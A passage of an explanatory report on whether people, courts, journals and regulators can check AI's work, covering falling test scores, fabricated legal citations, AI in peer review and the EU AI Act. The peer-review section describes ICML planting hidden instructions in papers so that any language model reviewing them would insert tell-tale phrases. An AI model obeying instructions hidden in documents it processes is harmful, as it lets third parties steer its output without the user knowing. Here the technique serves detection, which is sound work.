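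Many claims about safety fall near the bottom of the table because nobody can write "safe" as a formal statement, and because tests can refute such a claim much more easily than they can establish it. One harmful answer is enough to show that a model can give them, but if testers ask 10,000 questions and find none, they can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day could still give up to 300,000 harmful answers daily. The estimate also assumes that the testers' questions resemble those of ordinary users and that the model behaves the same way during a test as it does in normal use.

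The questions near the top are also the easiest for companies to train their models on, because an automatic check can mark millions of attempts without a human grader. AI is therefore likely to improve fastest where people depend least on their own judgement. Someone who has read that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem may reasonably conclude that it is very capable, but they can't use the proof checker that confirmed the result to decide whether to follow the AI's advice about their pension.

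## Are populations reasoning less well? IQ scores and school tests

When a claim can't be checked automatically, people have to read carefully and think it through. Average scores on tests of both skills have fallen in several rich countries, and commentators often blame technology. If AI caused the decline, the scores would be direct evidence that it weakens judgement. Even if it didn't, they indicate how well prepared people were when AI arrived.

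### The Flynn effect

Test publishers set the average IQ score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. They have to reset the scale from time to time, because for most of the twentieth century each generation did better than the one before. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites two large reviews that put it at about three points a decade. Some countries gained seven or eight, according to *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*

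At three points a decade, IQ scores rise by 15 points in 50 years, so a person with an average score at the end would have outscored 84% of people at the start. At that rate, the average adult of 1930 would score only about 76 on the 2010 scale. Most of those adults ran farms, shops and households competently, so general intelligence probably did not rise by that much. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles, such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern. More schooling and more practice with tests may explain part of the gains.

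In some countries, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. The Danish study cites evidence of this reversed Flynn effect in 13 countries.

### Brothers in Norway

Norway tests nearly all its young men for compulsory military service. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) analysed more than 730,000 of these test results from men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose across birth years up to 1975 and then fell.

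Some researchers had suggested that people with lower scores were having more children and passing on their genes. Immigration could also lower the average score. Both explanations concern which families the young men come from, so Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so the younger one is no more likely to inherit genes for lower scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that second sons usually score two points lower than first sons because of birth order. If second sons born ten years after their brothers score four points lower, something that changed during those ten years probably accounts for the other two points.

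The researchers found the same rise, peak and fall among brothers. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that in the simpler of their two analyses, scores fell much less within families than between them. The two declines matched only after the researchers adjusted for several things, including a growing number of men with no score, whose brothers tended to score low. The exact match therefore depends on the statistical model, but scores fell among brothers in both analyses. Men with higher scores also had more children than men with lower ones, which contradicts the theory about genes more directly.

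This is strong evidence that people's surroundings can lower their test scores, but it doesn't show which parts were responsible. The World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018) mentions food, air, new ways of teaching, and time spent on smartphones and computers. Smartphones can't have started the fall, because the first men affected took the test in the mid-1990s.

### Does the same score mean the same ability?

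Test scores can be compared fairly across generations only if people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each question right, whatever year they were born. Researchers call this measurement invariance. Suppose a vocabulary test from the 1950s asks for another word for "wireless" and counts "radio" as correct. A young person today who knows as many words as people did then might think of Wi-Fi and get it wrong. If a test has many such questions, scores will fall even if people know as many words as before.

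The Norwegian test could easily have this problem, because the armed forces have used it unchanged since 1954. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (2025), Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree examined the test's three parts: patterns of figures, similar words and mathematics. They found that most of the rise in scores up to 1993 came from the figure patterns, and most of the later fall came from words and mathematics.

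A fall in general ability, by contrast, should lower scores on every part of an IQ test. People who do well on one part tend to do well on the others, and psychologists treat whatever the parts have in common as general ability. Suppose that a change of one standard deviation in general ability changes the score on each part by 0.7 standard deviations. If general ability fell by 0.2 standard deviations, scores for words, mathematics and figure patterns would each fall by about 0.14. If scores for words and mathematics each fell by 0.2 while those for figure patterns held steady, the cause would more likely be something specific to words and mathematics.

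Nordmo and colleagues concluded that the fall did not reflect a change in general ability, and doubted that the rise did either. They warned against comparing generations on this test without correcting for changes in how it works. Their result is compatible with the comparison of brothers, since younger brothers are also less likely to know old-fashioned words.

One suggested cause is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to tools. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of research on conscripts, Storsve and colleagues attributed the fall in Norwegian scores to outdated vocabulary tests and to social and technological changes, such as people's reliance on digital tools for calculation. If they are right, offloading lowered scores long before chatbots existed, but mainly on the kind of task that people had handed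 over. Forgetting how to do sums by hand matters to someone who has to check a dose without a calculator, but it is a much smaller loss than becoming worse at reasoning.

### American volunteers

*Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) examined whether a similar reversal had occurred in the United States. It used data from 394,378 adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. The survey also included reasoning questions, and each person answered only some of them. The researchers compared people of the same age in different years, such as 18-year-olds in 2006 and in 2018.

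The table gives the average trend for people aged 18 to 60, converted into IQ points.

| Type of question | Years | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of shapes | 2006–2018 | −1.4 |
| Continuing a series of letters or numbers | 2006–2018 | −1.8 |
| Verbal reasoning | 2006–2018 | +0.3 |
| Rotating a solid object in the mind | 2011–2018 | +4.5 |

Scores fell most steeply among people aged 18 to 22 and among those without a four-year college degree. Northwestern University's press release, *Americans’ IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), also lists verbal reasoning among the abilities that declined, but in the paper, verbal reasoning scores barely changed when the researchers compared people of the same age.

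The study's main weakness is that people chose to take part, and the kinds of people who did so may have changed over the years. Dworak and colleagues think many early participants heard about the survey from instructors or at research conferences, whereas later ones were more likely to find it through social media or news articles. Suppose participants from universities averaged 110 and everyone else averaged 100. If the share from universities fell from 60% to 20%, the overall average would fall from 106 to 102, even if no American had become worse at the tests.

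People who came for a personality test may also have put less effort into the puzzles as time went on. But lower motivation should have reduced mental rotation scores too, especially since those questions were the hardest. A less academic sample probably should have had the same effect. Dworak and colleagues suggest that video games may have helped people with rotation. Dworak told the university that Americans' mental ability had not necessarily changed, and that people might just be getting worse at taking this kind of test.

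### Scores that fall in one study and rise in another

German pupils provide better evidence of a decline than the American volunteers. Across three large, representative samples of 19,474 secondary school pupils, scores for reasoning with figures fell by about five IQ points between 2012 and 2022. Outdated questions are an unlikely explanation, because the tasks showed measurement invariance, meaning that they measured the same ability in the same way across the samples.

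But a different set of representative samples, with 1,223 German speakers, shows the opposite trend. Their scores on pattern puzzles stagnated between 2001 and 2011 and then rose, so that by 2024 the overall gain averaged about four points a decade. The two sets of results overlap by about ten years and concern similar skills. The smaller samples give less precise estimates, and the groups differed in age and took different tests. Even so, it is hard to say whether German speakers as a whole are getting better or worse at abstract puzzles.

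Pilots in the Austrian armed forces also improved on most of the tests they took. Their scores on different tests stayed about as closely related as before. Some psychologists think that people increasingly specialise in particular skills, which would have made the scores less closely related.

Older Europeans are also scoring higher on cognitive tests. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* describes a study by Andrzejewski and colleagues of more than 128,000 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries. Between 2005 and 2022, the number of animals people could name in a minute rose by the equivalent of about four IQ points a decade. Immediate memory for a list of words improved by about three points a decade, but basic arithmetic improved by less than one.

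Much of the gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for age and education. Later participants were slightly younger when tested and had spent longer at school. Neither the improvements nor the Norwegian fall appeared to reflect a change in general intelligence.

These results are compatible with the falls among young people. Someone who was 65 in 2022 was born in about 1957, and Norwegian scores kept rising for people born up to almost two decades later. A country's older adults can therefore do better on such tests than people their age used to, even while its young adults do worse.

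### Reading and mathematics in PISA 2025

School tests are closer to everyday reading and reasoning than pattern puzzles are. In 2025, about 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. The OECD published the results in September 2026. Between 2015 and 2025, average scores across its member countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and only 7 in science.

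PISA reading scores peaked at 501 in 2012, and Thomas (2026) reported for Reuters in *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* that they had dropped to 466. Twenty points correspond roughly to a year of schooling. PISA's standard deviation is about 100, so a fall of 28 points is equivalent, relative to the spread of scores, to a fall of about four IQ points. A student with the average reading score of 2025 would have been at about the 39th percentile in 2015.

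The kind of reading that declined matters more for judging AI than the size of the decline. In its foreword to the results, the OECD says the most troubling decline is in students' ability to evaluate information, connect several sources and think critically about a text. A question testing these skills might give students a manufacturer's description of a bicycle helmet and a consumer group's test of it, then ask which better supports a claim about safety. Comparing a chatbot's answer with two web pages requires much the same skills.

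Students are also more likely to rush. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that "hasty reading", in which students read quickly and answer wrongly, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%.

Reading scores fell most among students from well-off families. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that their scores dropped 20 points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 4 points for disadvantaged students. Poverty and a lack of books at home therefore don't explain the decline well.

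### Did students try less hard?

PISA results don't affect students' grades, so a fall in scores could mean that students tried less hard rather than that they read less well. Students in OECD countries reported making less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* looks for signs of reduced effort in how students answered.

In most countries, reading scores have fallen more steeply since 2018 among students who took the reading test in the first hour than among those who took it in the second. The OECD assigns the order at random, so the two groups are comparable. If students now tired more quickly, those who took reading second should have fallen further behind. They scored more than ten points lower, but they had done so in earlier years too.

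The OECD also counted students who gave the same response to contradictory statements, for example that they are lonely at school and that they make friends easily there. A student who strongly agrees with both probably isn't reading them. Slightly fewer students answered this way in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

These checks make tiredness and careless clicking unlikely explanations. They are less useful for detecting students who make little effort from the start, because such students may do no worse in the second hour and can still answer a questionnaire honestly. Some hasty reading may be this kind of low effort.

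The difference between ability and effort may not matter much for judging AI, because a person who could evaluate a source but doesn't bother will accept the same wrong answers as one who can't. The difference matters more if people who make little effort on a test try harder when the answer affects them, as many presumably would with a question about their own health.

### Students who use chatbots

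Across OECD countries, 46% of students use AI chatbots at least once a week to help them learn. Schleicher (2026) reports in *PISA 2025* that students who used AI to summarise texts, do preliminary research on a new topic or draft written work scored on average about 20 points lower in science than students who didn't. But students who used a chatbot once or twice a week "to help them learn" scored about the same as those who never used one.

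The pattern also varies between countries. Students who regularly used chatbots to draft written work scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. Schleicher warns that AI use may not have caused the lower scores, because struggling students may be more likely to use it.

Trends in science scores suggest that he is right to be cautious. Suppose half of all students used chatbots for these tasks in 2025 and almost none did in 2022. If using them had lowered each of those students' scores by 20 points, the average science score would have fallen by ten points, but it hardly changed. Something else could have raised scores by ten points at the same time, but a simpler explanation is that most of the gap existed before the students had chatbots.

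Some of the trials described earlier found that plain chatbots harm learning, and PISA results can't rule out that this is happening in many schools. They only make it less likely that such harm had a large effect on average science scores by 2025.

PISA also asked whether schools taught students to assess AI-generated information. Among students who often used AI for learning, those who had received such lessons scored higher in science than those who had not. This is encouraging, but advantaged students are more likely to get these lessons, which may explain some of the difference. A higher science score also doesn't show that the lessons made anyone better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

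### Adults' skills

The OECD also tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. Average literacy had improved significantly over the previous decade only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or fallen in the other countries with earlier results.

Researchers have to be careful when comparing the two rounds. People took the first test on a laptop or on paper, but in 2023 they used a tablet. Those who found the tablet awkward may have scored lower than they would have on paper. In some countries, a much smaller share of the people contacted agreed to take part than in the first round. If those who agreed were better readers than those who refused, the true decline is larger than the published one.

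A national average can also fall because the population has aged or more people are taking the test in a second language. Neither change means individuals have lost skills, but a society with more weak readers may still have more trouble judging AI.

### When the declines began

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then, Norwegian scores had been falling for more than 25 years, and the American study had ended. The German pupils took their last test in 2022 or earlier. Interviewers for the adult survey worked from 2022 to 2023, when most adults had not yet used a chatbot. Chatbots can't have caused any of the older declines and can have had very little effect on the adult results.

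PISA is different because 2025 was the first round in which large numbers of students had chatbots. The OECD's figures for the decade and for the last three years imply the following changes in points. These are approximate because the OECD's averages for different periods don't always cover the same countries.

| Subject | 2015 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 | −14 |
| Mathematics | −13 | −9 |
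| Science | −7 | about 0 |

Half of the decade's fall in reading scores therefore happened in the last three years. At the earlier pace of two points a year, scores would have fallen by six points between 2022 and 2025, but they fell by about eight more than that. The decline began before chatbots, but that doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the extra eight points.

Other causes could also explain them. The students who took PISA in 2025 were about ten or eleven when the pandemic closed schools, although the OECD found no simple relationship between the length of closures and later reading scores. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) points to more screen time and less reading for pleasure. The share of students who spend over an hour a day on social media has risen by almost six percentage points since 2022.

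Results from primary schools are evidence against AI being the main cause of the falls in PISA scores. Schleicher finds that most of the falls followed lower scores in PIRLS, a reading test for children of about nine or ten. The latest PIRLS results in this comparison come from 2021, before any of the children had a chatbot. The match with PISA 2025 is rough, however, because PISA tests 15-year-olds and those children were only 13 or 14 in 2025.

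Comparisons between countries also provide little evidence that AI is the main reason reading scores have fallen. Schleicher names nine places with comparable reading scores where more than 40% of students use AI at least weekly to draft written work. Between 2022 and 2025, average reading scores rose in five of them: the Philippines, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Saudi Arabia. In the other four, Mongolia, Singapore, Macao and the Ukrainian regions that took part, scores fell by between four and nine points, less than the average OECD fall of 14. Scores fell by 13 points in Japan and 12 in Estonia, where students use AI less for schoolwork. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that AI helped. But if AI were the main cause of the decline, we would expect scores to have fallen more where students use it most.

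The older declines make it more plausible that AI could lower scores in future. The Norwegian brothers grew up in the same families only a few years apart, yet changes in their surroundings still affected their results.

The declines also make AI's effects harder to detect. Suppose reading scores are 20 points lower in 2029 than in 2022. The trend from before chatbots, if it had continued, would have produced 14 of those points. A researcher who attributed all 20 to AI would exaggerate its effect more than threefold, even if AI had caused all of the other six.

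### Do these tests measure the ability to judge AI?

Some of the skills in these tests are much more useful for judging AI than others. Being able to rotate a cube mentally doesn't help someone judge a chatbot's answer about a medicine. Abstract reasoning probably helps more, since people with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to follow wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. But those experiments used puzzles, and someone good at puzzles may still accept a false claim about tax law.

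PISA's harder reading questions come closest to testing the ability to judge AI, because comparing sources is an indirect way to check an answer. But students are given the texts to evaluate, whereas a chatbot user must first suspect that an answer might be wrong, then find other sources and work out whether they are independent of each other.

Students' opinions about checking information are a poor substitute for testing them on it. Across OECD countries, 83% of students agree that people should check information against other reliable sources before accepting it. Schleicher takes this as a sign that most students do check, but the question was about what people should do. These students' generation is also getting worse at reading-test questions about evaluating sources.

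Nobody has measured how much falling reading scores affect people's ability to catch AI's mistakes, but a rough calculation suggests the scale. Suppose a reader one standard deviation above average catches ten percentage points more of a chatbot's errors than an average reader does. The fall of 28 points since 2015, or 0.28 standard deviations, would then reduce the share of errors that an average 15-year-old catches by about three percentage points, for example from 40% to 37%. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, payment and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected by about 22 points. Unless reading matters several times more than this calculation assumes, incentives and feedback make a bigger difference than a decade of falling scores.

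An average can hide larger changes among weak readers. The gap between high and low performers in PISA is now the widest on record in all three subjects. Schleicher estimates that 29% of 15-year-olds in OECD countries, including those whom PISA doesn't cover, are low performers in reading, mathematics and science, up from 25% in 2022. They have trouble understanding simple texts or finding evidence in a graph. Many would struggle to check a long AI answer themselves, however strong their incentive, and would have to rely on someone else.

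## Courts, journals, regulators and the supply of experts

A 15-year-old who can't check a long AI answer may never need to if someone else checks it well. Few airline passengers could inspect an engine, but they fly safely because mechanics, regulators and accident investigators do the work for them. Courts, scientific journals and regulators could similarly judge AI for the public. But the people who work in them also use AI, which can weaken their checks in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

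### Three reviewers and one tool

An institution can be far more reliable than any of its members. If three reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a report and work independently, only 0.8% of the errors get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or eight in 1,000. If they all paste the report into the same AI tool, which also misses 20%, and add nothing of their own, they all miss the same 200 errors in 1,000, even though three people have still signed the report.

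Most real groups of reviewers would fall somewhere in between.

| How the reviewers work | Errors that all three miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 8 |
| Two rely on the tool and one works alone | 40 |
| A shared blind spot causes half of each reviewer's misses | about 101 |
| All three rely on the tool | 200 |

Adding reviewers can't fix a blind spot they all share. In the third row, ten reviewers would still miss 100 errors, but having one reviewer work without the tool cuts the misses from 200 to 40.

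A shared tool isn't always worse than independent review. If the tool missed only five errors in 1,000, three people who relied entirely on it would miss fewer errors than three independent reviewers. Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of the three independent reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of the correct statements, about 14% of those statements will draw at least one objection, which somebody has to settle.

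Courts have safeguards besides having a second person check the work. Each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case, most judgments are public, and lawyers who mislead a judge can be fined or suspended. Courts should therefore be at least as able as any other institution to catch AI's errors.

### How invented cases reach a court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for such a decision, it may invent a plausible case name, reference number and quotation. If the lawyer then puts these in a brief without looking them up, the court receives a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

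In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York, the passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them, and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

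Opposing lawyers often catch invented cases, and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Spotting an invented case takes little legal knowledge, because it only requires checking whether the case appears in court records. The Free Law Project, which publishes American court records, offers free tools for this, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

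A false claim about a real case is harder to catch, because someone has to read the case. Elrod (2026), writing for a US federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, said that the problem now often takes this form. The brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. It said, for instance, that an earlier court had reversed a penalty it had actually upheld. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer "corrected" a brief by deleting the quotation marks around invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

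### Are these errors becoming more common?

The database grew from 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 to 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer and data scientist who runs it, counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't think invented material is a major problem for the courts. In February, Elrod had written that the problem was getting worse.

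Part of the decline may only reflect the delay in finding decisions. The total rose by 879 between May and November, but the quarterly figures imply only about 710 decisions from those months. The rest were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the counts for the most recent quarters are likely to rise too.

The count also depends on how much people use AI, how many of its mistakes they catch before filing, and how many of the rest courts notice, as well as on how often AI makes mistakes. If people write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 5% of the drafts contain an invented case, and filers catch 80% of those, 100 bad filings reach the courts. If courts notice half of them, the database grows by 50. If people use AI twice as often the next year, it invents cases half as often, and filers still catch 80% of the bad drafts, another 100 bad filings reach the courts. If courts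 now notice 75% of them, the database grows by 75. Yearly additions have risen by half, even though the AI has improved and the number of bad filings that escape notice has fallen from 50 to 25.

A falling count can also mislead if AI stops inventing cases but starts misdescribing real ones, which courts notice less often. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. Those tools have probably improved since.

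Lower use of AI probably didn't cause the decline. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of the law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. AI probably invents fewer cases per filing now, but the count is poor evidence about subtler errors.

The database also covers some courts much better than others. Vaquill, a legal AI company, notes that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October came from the United States, where court records are easier to get. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so he misses errors that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

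In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 entries in October. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. About 64% of the entries involve people without a lawyer and 18% involve lawyers. Lee doesn't know how many filings each group wrote with AI, so these percentages don't show that lawyers are more careful.

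### When the judge's order contains the error

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew decisions after litigants pointed out errors, ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame* reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025), an intern in Judge Julien Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research, and Judge Henry Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had nothing to do with the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants.

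The judges responded differently, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate now has a second person independently review every draft, and has staff print and attach each cited case. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and added more levels of review. Printing the cases seems the better safeguard, because someone has to find each one in the records, whereas a ban works only if people obey it.

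A murder case in Georgia shows what can happen when two stages of checking use the same text. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor opposed the request in a brief she had drafted with AI, then drafted most of the order in which the trial judge refused it. Land (2026) wrote for the state's supreme court in *Payne v. State* that the order included case citations that were fake or did not support the point. The judge was supposed to check the prosecutor's argument independently but signed an order that repeated her errors.

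The supreme court listed nine such citations in the order and asked how they got there. The prosecutor then admitted to 12 more problems in her earlier briefs. The court cancelled the order, barred both sides from drafting the new one and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Catching the error did not undo all the harm, because the court still had to put off deciding Payne's appeal.

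Penalties haven't stopped lawyers from making these mistakes. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who cited invented cases after promising not to do it again. Elrod's court considered requiring everyone to certify that a person had checked any AI-written text, but dropped the idea because lawyers already have a duty to be accurate. In *Fletcher* it fined the lawyer $2,500. Fines may deter people who knowingly take a risk, but a lawyer who believes the chatbot doesn't know there is one.

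When a court condemns the use of a fake case, it can also help spread it, because the case's name then appears in a real judgment that a later search may find. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis, a large legal database, is starting to add a notice to decisions that mention unverifiable citations.

### Reviewers who use AI

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to judge each other's papers before publication, a check that was imperfect even before chatbots existed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, which found that whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which reviewers it got. In another experiment, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could identify some planted flaws.

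*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the best test so far of how AI affects reviewing. ICML, a machine learning conference, received 24,661 papers in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. It gave reviewers one of two rules. The strict rule banned language models. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

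To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each paper that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. They found that 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers had broken the ban, and rejected 497 of those reviewers' papers. The method was very unlikely to flag an innocent person, but it missed anyone who noticed the instructions or reworded the output.

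Many more reviewers probably broke the rule. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a language model. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, classified only about 52% of the reviews of strict-rule papers as fully human-written, compared with 37% for permissive-rule papers. But such detectors often classify reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI as AI-written, and they sometimes flag text written without any AI. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human reviews could produce about 500 false accusations among the 53,000 reviews written under the ban.

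To compare the rules, Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors would accept either rule and randomly moved 10% of them to the strict one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers who supervised the reviewing rated them slightly better, perhaps partly because of their length.

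This is reassuring evidence about the choice of rule but weaker evidence about AI. Pangram's results suggest the share of reviews with some AI text differed by only about 22 percentage points between the two groups. If AI help raised a paper's chance of acceptance by five points, the groups' acceptance rates would differ by about one point, too little for a trial of this size to detect. The rates could also be similar even if the conference accepted the wrong papers, or if all the reviewers of a paper missed the same flaw.

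The AI conference ICLR lets reviewers write with language models, whereas NeurIPS banned them from the core tasks of reviewing in 2025. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites Pangram's estimate that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI, another AI conference, added an official AI review to at least two human ones. Participants liked the AI review's technical comments but thought it should complement human reviews, not replace them.

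AAAI's arrangement has an advantage over reviewers' private use of chatbots because everyone knows which review came from the AI. In terms of the earlier calculation, it adds a reviewer that may miss different errors than the human reviewers do. The extra review helps only if the human reviewers form their own views before they read it.

### Can regulators test what companies say?

A conference can reject a paper that its reviewers don't believe, but a regulator who doubts a company's claims about an AI system needs people who can test the system and enough access to do it properly. Someone who can only type questions into the public version can't easily find out whether the company trained the model on the test questions, or what the company's own tests showed. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without legal power to demand such access, so the institute had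 to rely on companies' cooperation.

The European Union has given its regulators stronger powers. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand information, inspect premises and fine companies over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It is less clear whether the office has enough staff to use these powers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says in its preamble that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge. But the preamble explains the law without creating duties, and it leaves the funding to later budget decisions.

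National regulators are behind schedule. The same law postpones the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards were late and EU countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities. To help fill the gap, organisations that already inspect other products under EU law may assess certain AI systems for 18 months from July 2026 without separate approval under the AI Act. Their experience certifying products such as medical devices and lifts does not guarantee that they can judge whether a company tested its AI properly.

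Companies also make some of the first judgements themselves. If a company decides that its system does not count as high-risk despite being used in a high-risk area, it must write down its reasons and register the system. The authorities may ask to see those reasons, but with few staff they will probably do so in only a small share of cases. This shows that regulators started late, but not how well they will test AI once they have enough staff.

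### Who will be able to check in 2040?

Regulators, courts and companies need experts, and most experts gained their experience in junior jobs. A young lawyer learns what a real citation looks like by looking up hundreds of them, and a young programmer learns to find bugs by debugging their own code. If AI does junior work, companies have less reason to hire beginners. They also have less reason to train them, because a trained employee may take the skill to another company.

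Fewer students in the US are studying computing. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports October figures from the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from colleges. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. The undergraduate decline therefore sped up, from roughly 7% in the first year to 12% in the second.

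Enrolment figures can't show why students chose other subjects, so they don't support the article's title, which blames AI. Computing had grown unusually fast, and some decline might have followed the end of the technology industry's hiring boom even without AI. Many graduate students in American computing programmes come from abroad, so visa rules could explain part of the larger fall there. Some students may also have moved to new degrees in AI or data science that are counted under another heading.

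The evidence about jobs is more direct. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no such fall. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause, but interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired very heavily during the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected a whole company, which weakens these explanations but doesn't exclude them, because a company short of money may cut its junior programmers first even without AI.

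Even a large drop in hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. A profession might have 100 senior checkers, with four retiring each year and four juniors, each with eight years' experience, replacing them. If employers halved their hiring of juniors today, the profession would still have 100 senior checkers in eight years. It would then lose two a year, leaving 80 in year 18. Any extra juniors hired at that point would need another eight years to become senior checkers.

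The profession may not need all 100 if AI makes each checker more productive. Juniors could also learn by checking AI's work instead of producing their own, as long as someone shows them what they missed. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had AI's help learned less about debugging. Results like this are a reason to doubt that juniors will learn by checking without deliberate training. Nobody has yet followed people who began their careers with AI for long enough to see what kind of experts they become.

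### What the EU's AI Act requires of people

The EU's AI Act relies on companies being able to find or train people who understand AI well enough to oversee it. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required companies that make or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus took effect, companies have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that the stricter duty was a burden, especially for small companies.

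The old duty was vague too, and a company could probably have met either version with a training video. The French workshop showed that a course may make people warier of AI without clearly making them better at telling good answers from bad. Neither version of Article 4 requires companies to insert known errors into AI's work and count how many their staff catch, though such a rule would be much more useful.

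Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively, including by ignoring or reversing an output or stopping the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

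Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and a person with authority to reject an answer still has to notice that it is wrong. The Act sets a stronger requirement for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces on camera. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each would accept 20% of false matches and they judged independently, only 4% would get past both. But both start with a face the system has already picked as similar, so they may well make the same mistake.

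The Omnibus postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A company that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can in most cases keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

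## How individual reliance can shrink shared knowledge

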